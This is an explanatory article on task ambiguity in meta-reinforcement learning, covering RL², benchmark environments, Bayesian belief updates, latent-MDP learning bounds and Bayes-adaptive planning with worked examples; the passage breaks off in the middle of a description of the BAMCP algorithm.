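# Task ambiguity in meta-reinforcement learning and action selection under task uncertainty

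## Learning to adapt to an unknown task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one after little experience. The agent has to infer which task it is in from the states it visits and the rewards it receives. When this evidence fits more than one task, the agent faces task ambiguity. One response is to give the agent an explicit belief, which assigns a probability to each possible task, and use that belief to choose its actions. Researchers disagree about how often this helps.

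Researchers developed meta-reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning needs so much data. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, noted that the Atari-playing agents of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, or almost 40 days of continuous play, while a human player needed about two hours. They blamed the lack of a good prior, which forces the agent to learn about the world from scratch each time. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a robot cook. Training it from scratch in a customer's kitchen would be slow and possibly dangerous, but a robot that has already practised in many different kitchens only has to find out where the pots are in this one. This approach requires much more training beforehand, and the robot may adapt badly to kitchens unlike those it trained in.

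### Tasks, policies and returns

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. A full definition also includes a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in one episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

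A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one MDP, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t$. The policy only needs to see the current state, because the rewards and transitions never change and training can encode them in the policy's weights.

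Meta-reinforcement learning replaces the single MDP with a distribution over MDPs, $p(M)$, and each MDP drawn from it is a task. The tasks normally share their states and actions, so that one network can take the states as input and output the actions in every task, but they differ in their rewards, their transitions or both. For example, a robot with the same body and physics in two tasks might earn reward for running forward in one and backward in the other, so the best behaviours are opposite.

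A meta-reinforcement learning agent faces many tasks without being told which one it is in, whereas a multi-task reinforcement learning agent receives a label for the current task. Beck and colleagues show that the missing label makes the problem partially observable, because the full situation consists of the environment state and the identity of the task, and the agent observes only the state. The task stays fixed for as long as the agent remains in it, so evidence about its identity can accumulate. A policy that uses only the current state discards that evidence, so the agent needs its history of all the states, actions and rewards so far in the current task.

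### An outer loop and an inner loop

A reinforcement learning algorithm takes in data from an environment and produces a policy. People usually write such algorithms by hand. In meta-reinforcement learning, the algorithm is a function with adjustable parameters. This function is called the inner loop, and it adapts quickly to a single task. A second, slower algorithm called the outer loop tunes the parameters across many tasks.

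The outer loop's unit of experience is the meta-episode, a run of consecutive episodes in one task over which the agent adapts and is scored. Duan and colleagues call it a trial, and other authors call it a lifetime. A meta-episode of $N$ episodes with $H$ steps each has length $H^+ = N \times H$. The environment returns to a starting state after each episode, but the task stays the same.

Experimenters must also decide which episodes count toward the agent's score. Some give the agent a few free episodes to explore and count only what comes after. Others count every reward from the first step. Beck and colleagues point out that the two rules lead to different exploration, since the agent can take risks in free episodes without lowering its score. When every step counts, the agent should give up reward to gather information only if that information is likely to earn more later in the meta-episode.

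Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) uses an ordinary gradient update as its inner loop, and the outer loop searches for starting weights from which one or a few such updates work well. The agent changes its weights in every new task, but only after collecting whole episodes. A recurrent agent keeps its weights fixed after training and adapts through memory, so its behaviour can change from one step to the next. However, a gradient update can, under some conditions, still make progress on a task from outside the training distribution, where a trained memory may fail.

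### RL² step by step

RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning", is the simplest version of the recurrent approach, and later methods still use it as the baseline. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues published the same idea in the same month in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016).

1. The outer loop draws a task from $p(M)$ and sets the hidden state of a recurrent network, the vector that serves as its memory, to a fixed starting value.
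2. At step $t$ the network reads the current state $s_t$, the previous action $a_{t-1}$ and the previous reward $r_{t-1}$. Duan and colleagues add a termination flag $d_{t-1}$, which equals 1 if the last step ended an episode. At the very first step no previous action or reward exists, and zeros stand in for them.
3. The network combines this input with its old hidden state to produce a new one: $h_t = f_\theta(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1}, h_{t-1})$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.
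4. An output layer turns $h_t$ into action probabilities. The agent samples an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a next state.
5. When an episode ends, the environment resets and the hidden state does not. Whatever the network has stored about the task carries over into the next episode.
6. After $N$ episodes the meta-episode is over. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to raise the return, the loop draws a new task, and the hidden state goes back to its starting value.

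The quantity that the last step pushes up is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right],$$

the expected discounted reward over the whole meta-episode, averaged over tasks. It is the only training signal. The network never receives the correct task label, not even during training, and no part of the loss asks it to predict the task, the next state or the next reward. Adaptation arises because it pays: if different tasks call for different behaviour, a network that ignores its history will earn less than one that uses it.

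Unlike ordinary policies, the policy here takes the reward as an input, because the reward function is part of what the agent does not know. Each reward is therefore evidence about the task. The policy also receives the previous action, because a reward or a change of state means little without the action that led to it.

After training, the weights stay fixed. In a new task, only steps 2 to 5 run, and the agent must store everything it learns about the task in the hidden state.

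Duan and colleagues tested this in randomly generated mazes that the agent saw through a simulated camera. The target stayed in the same place for two episodes, so the sensible plan was to search for it in the first and go straight to it in the second. On small mazes, the average successful route fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of mazes the second route was no longer than the first. The agent's memory was imperfect, and in some runs it found the target and then searched for it again.

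In the same paper, Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on a simpler bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which gives a reward with its own unknown probability. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² collected 6.7 units of reward on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed strategy with strong optimality guarantees, and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it performed as well as that strategy. The network could evidently represent the better strategy but had not learned it from reward alone.

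In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) still give their agent the same four inputs, but they replace the small recurrent memory with a larger one and add summaries of earlier episodes. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the protocol to a language model, which plays several episodes of one task with all their transcripts in its context window and adapts without any weight update. Other researchers keep the recurrent network and add a second loss that trains part of it to identify the task. The best-known example is VariBAD, which learns a belief over tasks in this way.

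### The benchmark tasks

Most of the experiments in this literature come from a small set of simulated environments.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) uses a gridworld of 5 by 5 cells. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. One cell, never right beside the start, is the goal, and the agent cannot see which. Each step on an ordinary cell gives a reward of −0.1, and each step on the goal gives +1. After 15 steps the agent returns to the corner, and a meta-episode has four such episodes, or 60 steps. If the goal is in the opposite corner, eight moves away, an agent that walks straight there collects −0.1 seven times and +1 eight times, for a total of 7.3 before discounting. An agent that never finds the goal ends the episode with −1.5. Moving is easy, so the score depends almost entirely on how well the agent searches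 and remembers.

Simulated running tasks put a body in a physics engine and vary what counts as good running. Finn, Abbeel and Levine set up the standard versions in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced MAML. In the speed version, a two-dimensional "cheetah" has a hidden target speed between 0 and 2, and its reward is minus the gap between its current speed and the target. In the direction version, the reward is its speed in a hidden direction, forward or backward, so there are only two tasks. Zintgraf and colleagues add a walking robot whose physics changes from task to task. Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, count 65 parameters in that environment, which gives it by far the largest space of tasks in the group.

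**Meta-World.** Critics of the running tasks found them too narrow to say much about learning new skills. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, responded with 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm, among them opening a door, closing a drawer and pushing an object to a target. The arm receives 39 numbers at each step, including the positions of its gripper and of the objects. The usual score is the success rate, which typically asks whether the object ends up within a few centimetres of its goal. Three settings matter for meta-reinforcement learning:

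- **ML1** uses a single skill, such as pushing. The agent trains on 50 combinations of object and goal positions and then faces 50 new ones. The benchmark hides the goal coordinates, so the agent has to find the target from its rewards.
- **ML10** uses 10 different skills for training and 5 others for testing.
- **ML45** uses 45 skills for training and 5 others for testing.

Tasks vary much more in ML10 and ML45 than in ML1. ML1 tasks differ by a few numbers, as they do in the speed version of the cheetah. ML10 and ML45 include distinct skills, such as opening a window and reaching for a puck, and the agent gets no label identifying the skill it needs. When Yu and colleagues ran RL² on ML10, it succeeded in 86.9% of attempts on the training skills and 35.8% on the held-out ones. Najar and colleagues have since reported success rates above 50% on the held-out skills of both ML10 and ML45.

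Scores from different papers are hard to compare, however. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that the benchmark's reward functions had changed without proper documentation. Solving the pick-and-place task gave a reward of up to about 1,200 per step in the old version and gives 10 in the new one. RL² did much worse with the old rewards, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input and the large numbers disrupt its training. Descriptions of what the agent can see also differ. McLean and colleagues write that the benchmark blanks out the goal coordinates in meta-reinforcement learning, while Najar and colleagues include them in ML10 and ML45, which leaves the agent only the skill to identify. The test itself can also differ. Melo's *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) uses a simplified "ML45-Train" setting, which tests the agent on the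 same 45 skills it trained on, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it adapts to a new skill.

In all of these environments, the agent has to act before it can be sure of its task. Suppose the cheetah runs at a speed of 1.0 and receives a reward of −0.5. The target could be 0.5 or 1.5, so the agent can't tell from that one reward whether to slow down or speed up. It still has to take the next step, and that step counts towards its score. How should the agent act while several tasks are still consistent with its observations?

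## Observations that fit several tasks

Whether several tasks fit what an agent has seen depends on how much of its experience the agent can use. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* gives the narrowest definition, which is based on one step at a time.

### One step or a whole history

Melo's agent embeds each step's state, action, reward and termination flag in a vector called a working memory, written $\phi(s_t, a_t, r_t, \eta_t)$. Melo defines a task as a probability distribution over the working memories an agent produces while acting in it. The distributions of two tasks can overlap, and a working memory from the overlap could have come from either task. Melo refers to this overlap as ambiguity.

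The cheetah that earned −0.5 at a speed of 1.0 shows why this definition is not enough. That step lies in the overlap between the tasks with targets of 0.5 and 1.5. If the cheetah then speeds up to 1.1 and the reward falls to −0.6, the second step also fits two targets, 0.5 and 1.7. Only 0.5 fits both steps, so together they identify the task even though each is ambiguous by itself.

An overlap between single steps is therefore harmless as long as the agent remembers other steps that distinguish the tasks. The agent can't tell tasks apart when they share its whole history. A history is ambiguous if at least two tasks from the distribution give a positive probability to every reward and next state in it, given the agent's actions. In a noisy environment, almost no history rules out a task completely, so in practice ambiguity is a matter of degree, measured by the agent's belief over tasks.

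Working memories also omit the next state, so two robots with different physics can produce the same working memory and differ only in what happens next. Evidence about transitions comes from comparing consecutive steps.

Some methods assume that a single step always identifies the task. *FOCAL* (2020), which learns from recorded data, assumes that each combination of state, action, reward and next state belongs to exactly one task. This assumption fails in the cheetah tasks, and it also fails in the gridworld, where a step on an empty cell gives −0.1 in every task whose goal is elsewhere.

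### How evidence accumulates

An agent that knows the possible tasks can compute the probability of each one from its history. After each step, it multiplies each task's probability by the probability of the observed reward and next state under that task, then rescales the results to add up to 1 (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021, *RL for Latent MDPs*).

With two tasks the rescaling cancels out, and the rule becomes a statement about odds. If $b_t(1)$ and $b_t(2)$ are the agent's beliefs in the two tasks at step $t$, then

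$$\frac{b_{t+1}(1)}{b_{t+1}(2)} = \frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)} \times \frac{P_1(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, R_1(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{P_2(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, R_2(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)},$$

where $R_i(r \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reward $r$ in task $i$. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours task 1, a ratio below 1 favours task 2, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. The agent's own policy does not appear in the formula, because the agent chose its action from the same history whichever task it was in.

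Suppose a signal appears with probability 0.6 at each step in task 1 and 0.4 in task 2, and the agent starts with even odds. Each time the signal appears, the odds of task 1 are multiplied by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each time it doesn't, they are divided by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of steps with the signal minus the number without it. To be 95% sure of task 1, the agent needs odds of 19 to 1. A lead of seven gives odds of 17 to 1, or 94.5%, and a lead of eight gives almost 26 to 1, or 96%, so the agent needs a lead of eight.

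In task 1 the lead grows by only 0.2 per step on average, because four steps in ten go the wrong way. An agent that keeps watching until its belief in one of the tasks passes 95% needs about 37 steps on average, and in about 4% of cases it settles on the wrong task. The same calculation for other probabilities shows how fast the cost rises as the tasks become more alike:

| Probability of the signal in task 1 and task 2 | Lead needed for 95% | Average number of steps |
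|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 8 | 37 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 74 | about 3,300 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | none is enough | never |

When the gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, the number of steps grows by a factor of about 90. For small gaps, the number of steps is roughly proportional to one over the gap squared. In the last row, every likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay even no matter how long the agent watches.

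### When waiting helps

In some environments, an agent can pursue reward from the start and resolve the task ambiguity along the way. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that moves around a city without weather sensors. The weather changes the pavement and so changes how the robot moves, which means every step gives it evidence about the weather, wherever it is going. Similarly, any change of speed helps the cheetah locate its target.

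In other environments, the agent can tell the tasks apart only by taking a particular action. In *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti and Tamar (2024) describe an agent that must cross unknown terrain in the dark. If it lights a torch first, it can see which terrain it is in and choose its direction. The gridworld is similar, because the agent finds the goal only by stepping on it. An agent that stands still on an empty cell keeps receiving a reward of −0.1. Every task with its goal elsewhere gives that same reward, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. The agent learns nothing by waiting, so it has to explore, even though the exploratory steps may earn nothing in themselves.

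Mutti and Tamar adapt a procedure for this situation from earlier work and analyse it. They assume that the agent has learned a perfect description of every task in training. They also assume that, for any two tasks, the agent can reach at least one state where an action's next-state probabilities differ between the tasks by at least some amount $\lambda$. The procedure has five steps.

1. Pick two of the remaining candidate tasks at random.
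2. Find the state and action for which their predictions differ most.
3. Go there repeatedly, take the action and record the next states.
4. Multiply the likelihood ratios of those observations and discard the less likely task.
5. When one candidate remains, follow its best policy for all the remaining episodes.

Because of this search, the agent earns less reward than one that knew the task from the start. The loss can grow with the square root of the number of episodes, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the condition on $\lambda$ limits it to logarithmic growth. However, Mutti and Tamar prove that under this condition alone the loss must also grow at least in proportion to the number of tasks, so it is still large when there are thousands of possible tasks. The loss is smaller if a few "revealing policies" are informative in every task, as the torch is in every terrain.

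Ambiguity is also harmless while the best action is the same in all the tasks that remain possible. Suppose an agent in the gridworld has narrowed the goal down to two cells, both further along its current row. It should keep moving along the row in either case, and the ambiguity starts to matter only when the agent reaches the first of the two cells.

An experiment in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some benchmark tasks are of this kind. It compared the paper's own agent, which has a network trained to identify the task, with DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns a model of its environment but has no such network. The paper's agent scored only slightly higher than DreamerV3 on a hopping robot with varying mass (580 to 555) and a walking robot with varying friction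 (581 to 524). The gap was much larger when the cheetah's target speed varied (664 to 179) and when a four-legged robot had to run in a hidden direction (650 to −4). Nakhaei and colleagues attribute this pattern to how much the best policies differ from task to task. The comparison is imperfect because both agents learned from recorded data, and the researchers suspect that DreamerV3 also exploited errors in its learned model.

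### Noise, changing conditions and short memories

An agent can be sure of its task and still unable to predict its next observation, because some environments are random. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More data can reduce only the epistemic kind. In the signal example, the agent starts with epistemic uncertainty about which task it is in, and observation gradually removes it. The aleatoric uncertainty remains, since the signal still fails to appear in 40% of steps once the agent is sure that it is in task 1. This randomness also slows the inference, because each misleading step cancels an informative one.

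Task ambiguity is a form of epistemic uncertainty, but it differs from the kind Gavenski and colleagues measure, which is a network's uncertainty about how to act on an observation unlike those in its training data. An agent may know every task in the distribution perfectly and still not know which one it is in.

The rule for multiplying odds assumes that the task stays fixed. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026), a method for learning from demonstrations, deals with the more general case in which a hidden condition changes from step to step, with each value depending on the one before. Old evidence then becomes less useful over time. Suppose the two tasks in the signal example could swap with a probability of 5% before every step. The agent would have to move its belief a little towards even odds each time, to allow for a swap it did not see. Even if the signal appeared at every step, the agent's belief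 in task 1 would never rise above about 91%. With a fixed task, the same run of signals would take that belief past 95% after eight steps and past 99% after twelve.

Limited memory can bring back ambiguity that the agent has already resolved. Melo's agent keeps a fixed number of working memories in a queue and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. In the gridworld, an agent of this type whose queue holds five steps might find the goal in the opposite corner during the first episode and stay there until the episode ends. It starts the next episode eight moves away. After five moves, the queue has dropped every step at the goal and holds only steps on empty cells, which fit every task whose goal is not among those cells.

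In the signal example, the same limit caps how sure the agent can ever be. With room for seven steps, even seven signals in a row raise its belief to only 94.5%. With room for 20 steps, a typical stretch of task 1 has 12 steps with the signal and 8 without. That lead of four gives a belief of about 84%, no matter how many steps came before.

The agent can avoid this loss by keeping a running summary instead of the steps themselves. In the signal example, a single number, the lead, holds all the agent needs to know about its past. The loss is also avoided if the tasks are so different that any short stretch of experience identifies the task. Chen and colleagues call a set of tasks $N$-step decodable if no sequence of $N$ states, together with the actions between them, is possible in more than one task. A memory that holds such a sequence is then always long enough. The gridworld is not $N$-step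 decodable for any small $N$, since an agent can wander over empty cells for a long time.

### What ambiguity costs in training

So far the agent has known the possible tasks, but during training it has to discover them from experience that carries no task labels. Theorists study this problem with the latent MDP, in which the environment draws one of $K$ tasks at the start of each episode and hides which one it drew. An episode here corresponds to a meta-episode, and $H^+$ again stands for its length in steps. Theorists ask how many meta-episodes a learner needs to find a policy whose expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

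The general answer is discouraging. Kwon and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in the worst case, any learner needs a number of meta-episodes that grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{|S||A|}{K}\right)^{K} \frac{1}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The number of tasks is in the exponent. With 20 states and 5 actions, and leaving out $\epsilon$ and constant factors, the formula gives 2,500 for two tasks and 3.2 million for five.

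The proof uses a set of tasks that works like a combination lock. Task 1 gives a reward only if the agent takes one secret action at each of $K$ steps. Any mistake sends the agent to a dead end, where it stays until the meta-episode ends. The other tasks never give a reward and serve to hide the secret actions. At each step one of them reverses the rule, so the secret action leads to the dead end and every other action leads onwards. As a result, the agent reaches the dead end equally often whatever it does. From a wrong sequence of actions, the learner learns only that this sequence is wrong, so it has to try sequences one by one. With 10 actions and 5 tasks there are 100,000 sequences.

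Tasks that share their transitions and differ only in their rewards, as in the gridworld, are not much easier in general. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* that the number of meta-episodes needed can still grow as $(|S||A|)$ raised to a power of order $\sqrt{K}$. Their algorithm has an exponent of at most $2K - 1$. If the rewards within each task are deterministic, as in the gridworld, the exponent drops to the order of $\log K$. They also showed that the learner can find a nearly optimal policy even when it cannot identify the true reward functions, because it only has to predict what the agent will observe under each policy, and several sets of reward functions may give the same predictions.

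The 2021 paper left open whether any algorithm could come close to the lower bound when tasks also differ in their transitions. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm that does so without further assumptions about the tasks. The number of tasks must be small and fixed, and meta-episodes must last more than $2K$ steps. "Tractable" is relative here, since even for two tasks the guarantee contains the number of states raised to the 18th power.

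The exponential growth disappears under either of two conditions. The first is that the learner finds out the true task at the end of each meta-episode. Kwon and colleagues showed that a polynomial number of meta-episodes is then enough, with no assumption about how much the tasks differ. The agent still has to act without knowing its task, but the learner can sort the data by task afterwards.

The other condition is separation, which lets the learner infer the label from the data. A set of tasks is strongly separated if, for every state and action, any two tasks differ by at least $\delta$ in their probabilities of next states and rewards. Kwon and colleagues measured this difference by adding up the gaps between the probabilities of each possible next state and reward. Their guarantee also required meta-episodes with a length proportional to $1/\delta^4$, and either fairly good initial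 estimates of the tasks or further assumptions that let the learner obtain them.

Chen and colleagues removed the need for good initial estimates and found almost exactly how long the meta-episodes must be. They measure the difference by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two tasks give to the same event, and they compare next states only. A learner that works for every strongly separated set of tasks with a polynomial number of meta-episodes needs a length of at least the order of

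$$H^+ \approx \frac{\log(K/\epsilon)}{\delta^2}.$$

A slightly greater length, with the number of states and $1/\delta$ also inside the logarithm, is enough. The threshold is roughly the number of steps an agent needs to identify its task with error probability $\epsilon$. It grows as $1/\delta^2$, much as in the signal example, where a gap ten times smaller required about 90 times as many steps. Chen and colleagues also bound the probability of picking the wrong task after $t$ steps by $K e^{-\delta^2 t/2}$. For two tasks and a gap of 0.2, this guarantees 95% accuracy after about 185 steps. The signal example needed 37 on average. The bound is larger because it has to hold for every strongly separated set of tasks and for a fixed number of steps.

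Many sets of tasks are not strongly separated, including the gridworld, where most steps look the same in most tasks. Chen and colleagues extend their result to tasks that the agent can tell apart under any policy, even if some individual steps are uninformative. For $N$-step decodable tasks, a meta-episode just long enough to reveal the task once is too short. The required length is $2N$, and they prove that a learner with much shorter meta-episodes can again need exponentially many of them.

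All the lower bounds describe the worst case, in which tasks look almost identical but reward very different behaviour. Two cheetah tasks with target speeds of 1.00 and 1.01 are barely separated, but an agent that confuses them loses only 0.01 of reward per step. In a small experiment with randomly generated sets of seven tasks, Kwon and colleagues found that their learner reached the best policy at every level of separation they tried, as long as it began with good estimates. Its estimates of the tasks improved more slowly when separation was weak. When it began with random estimates and received no labels, it got stuck with a poor policy.

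Separation makes the tasks easier to learn, but calculating the best behaviour remains hard even once the learner knows them. Chen and colleagues prove that even approximating the value of the best policy is NP-hard for strongly separated tasks, which means no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. Their algorithm plans over every possible history for the first $W$ steps, then commits to the most likely task. Its running time grows as $(|S||A|)^W$, where $W$ is the number of steps needed to identify the task. For two tasks with a gap of 0.2 and an error of 5%, $W$ is about 185, so even ten state-action pairs would give around $10^{185}$ histories.

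## Acting on a belief about the task

An agent that knows how probable each task is still has to choose an action. It could act as if the most probable task were the true one, or it could choose the action with the highest average reward across the tasks. Neither rule accounts for the information an action can provide, which the agent may use for many steps afterwards. The Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) accounts for this by making the agent's belief part of the state.

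### The belief as part of the state

Let $b_t(M)$ be the probability that the agent gives to task $M$ after $t$ steps. Before the first step it equals the prior, $b_0(M) = p(M)$, which is how often the task comes up in the task distribution. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and observes reward $r$ and next state $s'$. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(M) = \frac{b_t(M)\, P_M(s' \mid s, a)\, R_M(r \mid s, a)}{\sum_{M'} b_t(M')\, P_{M'}(s' \mid s, a)\, R_{M'}(r \mid s, a)}$$

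With two tasks, this reduces to the odds rule from the signal example.

The state of the BAMDP is the pair $(s, b)$, which many authors call a hyperstate. Its rules are the rules of the individual tasks, averaged with the belief as weights. From $(s, b)$, action $a$ leads to next state $s'$ and reward $r$ with probability

$$P^+(s', r \mid s, b, a) = \sum_M b(M)\, P_M(s' \mid s, a)\, R_M(r \mid s, a),$$

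and the expected reward is

$$R^+(s, b, a) = \sum_M b(M)\, \bar r_M(s, a),$$

where $\bar r_M(s, a)$ is the expected reward in task $M$. The next belief, $b'$, needs no probability of its own, because Bayes' rule fixes it once the agent has seen $s'$ and $r$.

The agent does not know the rules of its task, but it knows the rules of the BAMDP, which depend only on the possible tasks and its own belief. In principle it can therefore find the best behaviour by planning, as in any MDP with known rules. In the BAMDP, the agent's uncertainty about the task becomes randomness in the outcomes of its actions. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a caterpillar that does not know what reward it will get from eating a certain bush. In the BAMDP, its first bite is a random event with several possible outcomes, each leading to a different belief.

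The value of a hyperstate is the highest expected reward that the agent can still collect from it. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which works backwards from the last step:

$$V_t(s, b) = \max_a \left[ R^+(s, b, a) + \gamma \sum_{s', r} P^+(s', r \mid s, b, a)\, V_{t+1}(s', b') \right], \qquad V_{H^+}(s, b) = 0.$$

The policy that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal. No other policy has a higher expected return over the task distribution, although an agent that knew its task from the start could do better. Information adds to an action's value only through $V_{t+1}(s', b')$, which is larger when the new belief allows better actions later, and the equation contains no separate bonus for it.

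The horizon $H^+$ in this equation covers the whole meta-episode because the belief carries over from one episode to the next. If the agent planned only to the end of the current episode, it would have no reason to explore in the last few steps of the first episode, even when a discovery there would help in all the later ones.

### A worked example

Suppose that two tasks are equally likely and that the agent has four actions. Nothing changes from step to step except the agent's belief.

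| Action | Reward in task 1 | Reward in task 2 | Average at even odds | Reveals the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +10 | −20 | −5 | Yes, through its reward |
| Right | −20 | +10 | −5 | Yes, through its reward |
| Safe | +1 | +1 | +1 | No |
| Check | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |

The agent has ten steps, and later rewards count as much as early ones. Once it knows the task, it earns 10 per step, so nine such steps are worth 90. The Bellman equation compares the first actions as follows.

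- **Check** costs 1 and leaves nine steps with full knowledge: −1 + 90 = 89.
- **Left** earns 10 or −20 with equal probability and also reveals the task: ½(10 + 90) + ½(−20 + 90) = 85. Right has the same value.
- **Safe** earns 1 and leaves the agent with nine steps and the same uncertainty. The best it can do then is to check, which is worth −1 + 80 = 79, so the total is 80.

The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to check first, which gives a return of 89. An agent that knew the task would earn 100. The difference of 11 is the penalty of 1 for checking plus the reward of 10 that the agent could not collect during that step.

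An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward earns only 10. At even odds, that action is Safe. Playing Safe gives no information about the task, so the agent's belief doesn't change and it plays Safe at every step.

Checking pays only if there is time left to use the answer. With $n$ steps, checking first earns $10n - 11$ and playing Safe throughout earns $n$:

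| Steps available | Check first | Guess Left or Right first | Safe throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 89 | 85 | 10 |

With one step, Safe is best. With two steps, the check already pays for itself.

The best action also depends on the belief. If the agent gives task 1 probability $b$, Left earns $10b - 20(1 - b) = 30b - 20$ on average, and Check earns −1. Both reveal the task, so the expected reward from the remaining steps is the same after either. Left is therefore better than Check when $30b - 20 > -1$, that is, when $b$ is above 19/30, or about 0.63. By symmetry, Right is better than Check when $b$ is below 11/30, and between these two values the agent should check. These thresholds hold whenever at least two steps remain. At the last step, information about the task is no longer useful, and Left is better than Safe only when $b$ is above 0.7.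 An agent with a belief of 0.65 should therefore go Left if two steps remain and play Safe if only one does.

### The cost of exact planning

The Bellman equation for an unknown MDP is much older than meta-reinforcement learning. Zintgraf and colleagues, who built VariBAD on it, cite Bellman (1956) and Martin (1967). Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, credit the earliest formulation to a 1959 paper by Bellman and Kalaba. In that formulation, each action changes both the state of the world and the agent's model of it. Control engineers studied the same problem in the 1960s as "dual control". The BAMDP in its usual form comes from Duff (2002).

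In Duff's version, the agent knows the states, actions and rewards but none of the transition probabilities, so it has to consider more than a few possible tasks. Its belief is a table of counts that records how often each action in each state has led to each next state. If an action has led to state A three times and to state B once, the agent expects A with probability 3/4. If A follows again, the estimate rises to 4/5. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2016) show in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that if any state can follow any other, the planner has to consider $|S|^t$ hyperstates at step $t$. With 25 states, this is about 95 trillion after ten steps.

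Planning over beliefs is easier when there are only a few possible tasks, but it is still hard. A belief is then a few numbers that add up to 1, and a planner can round them to the nearest percentage point. This leaves 101 beliefs for two tasks, 4.6 million for five and 4.3 trillion for ten, and the planner needs a value for every combination of belief and environment state. Arumugam and Singh show that the computation required for exact planning is proportional to the number of these combinations and to the number of steps. They also point out that once the agent has identified its task, it can follow the best policy for that task, so the planner no longer needs to reason about learning. They call the number of steps this identification takes in the worst case the information horizon. They also group similar beliefs together, which reduces the computation further but makes the plan only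 approximately optimal.

Zintgraf and colleagues list two obstacles besides planning: the designer usually does not know the form of the reward and transition functions, and even the belief update may require too much computation to do exactly.

Planning with the belief held fixed needs much less computation. The agent averages all possible tasks into a single "mean MDP", solves it, acts, updates its belief and solves the new average. *EUBRL* (2025) describes this as a simple and effective alternative to full planning. In the example above, though, the agent chooses Safe forever, because Left and Right each have an average reward of −5 and the planner doesn't account for how a check would change the belief. Researchers therefore often add a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. This makes the agent explore, but the bonus has to be tuned, and it is hard to express detailed prior knowledge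 as a bonus.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) approximates a solution to the full problem by simulation. Its algorithm, BAMCP, builds a tree of possible futures before each real action.

1. Draw one task at random from the current belief.
2. Simulate an episode in this task. Choose each action from the results of earlier simulations that reached the same point with the same history, with some preference for actions that they have seldom tried.
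3. When the simulation leaves the part of the tree built so far, add a new node and finish the episode with a simple default policy.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for every action taken along the way.
5. Repeat until time runs out, then take the action with the highest average in the real environment.

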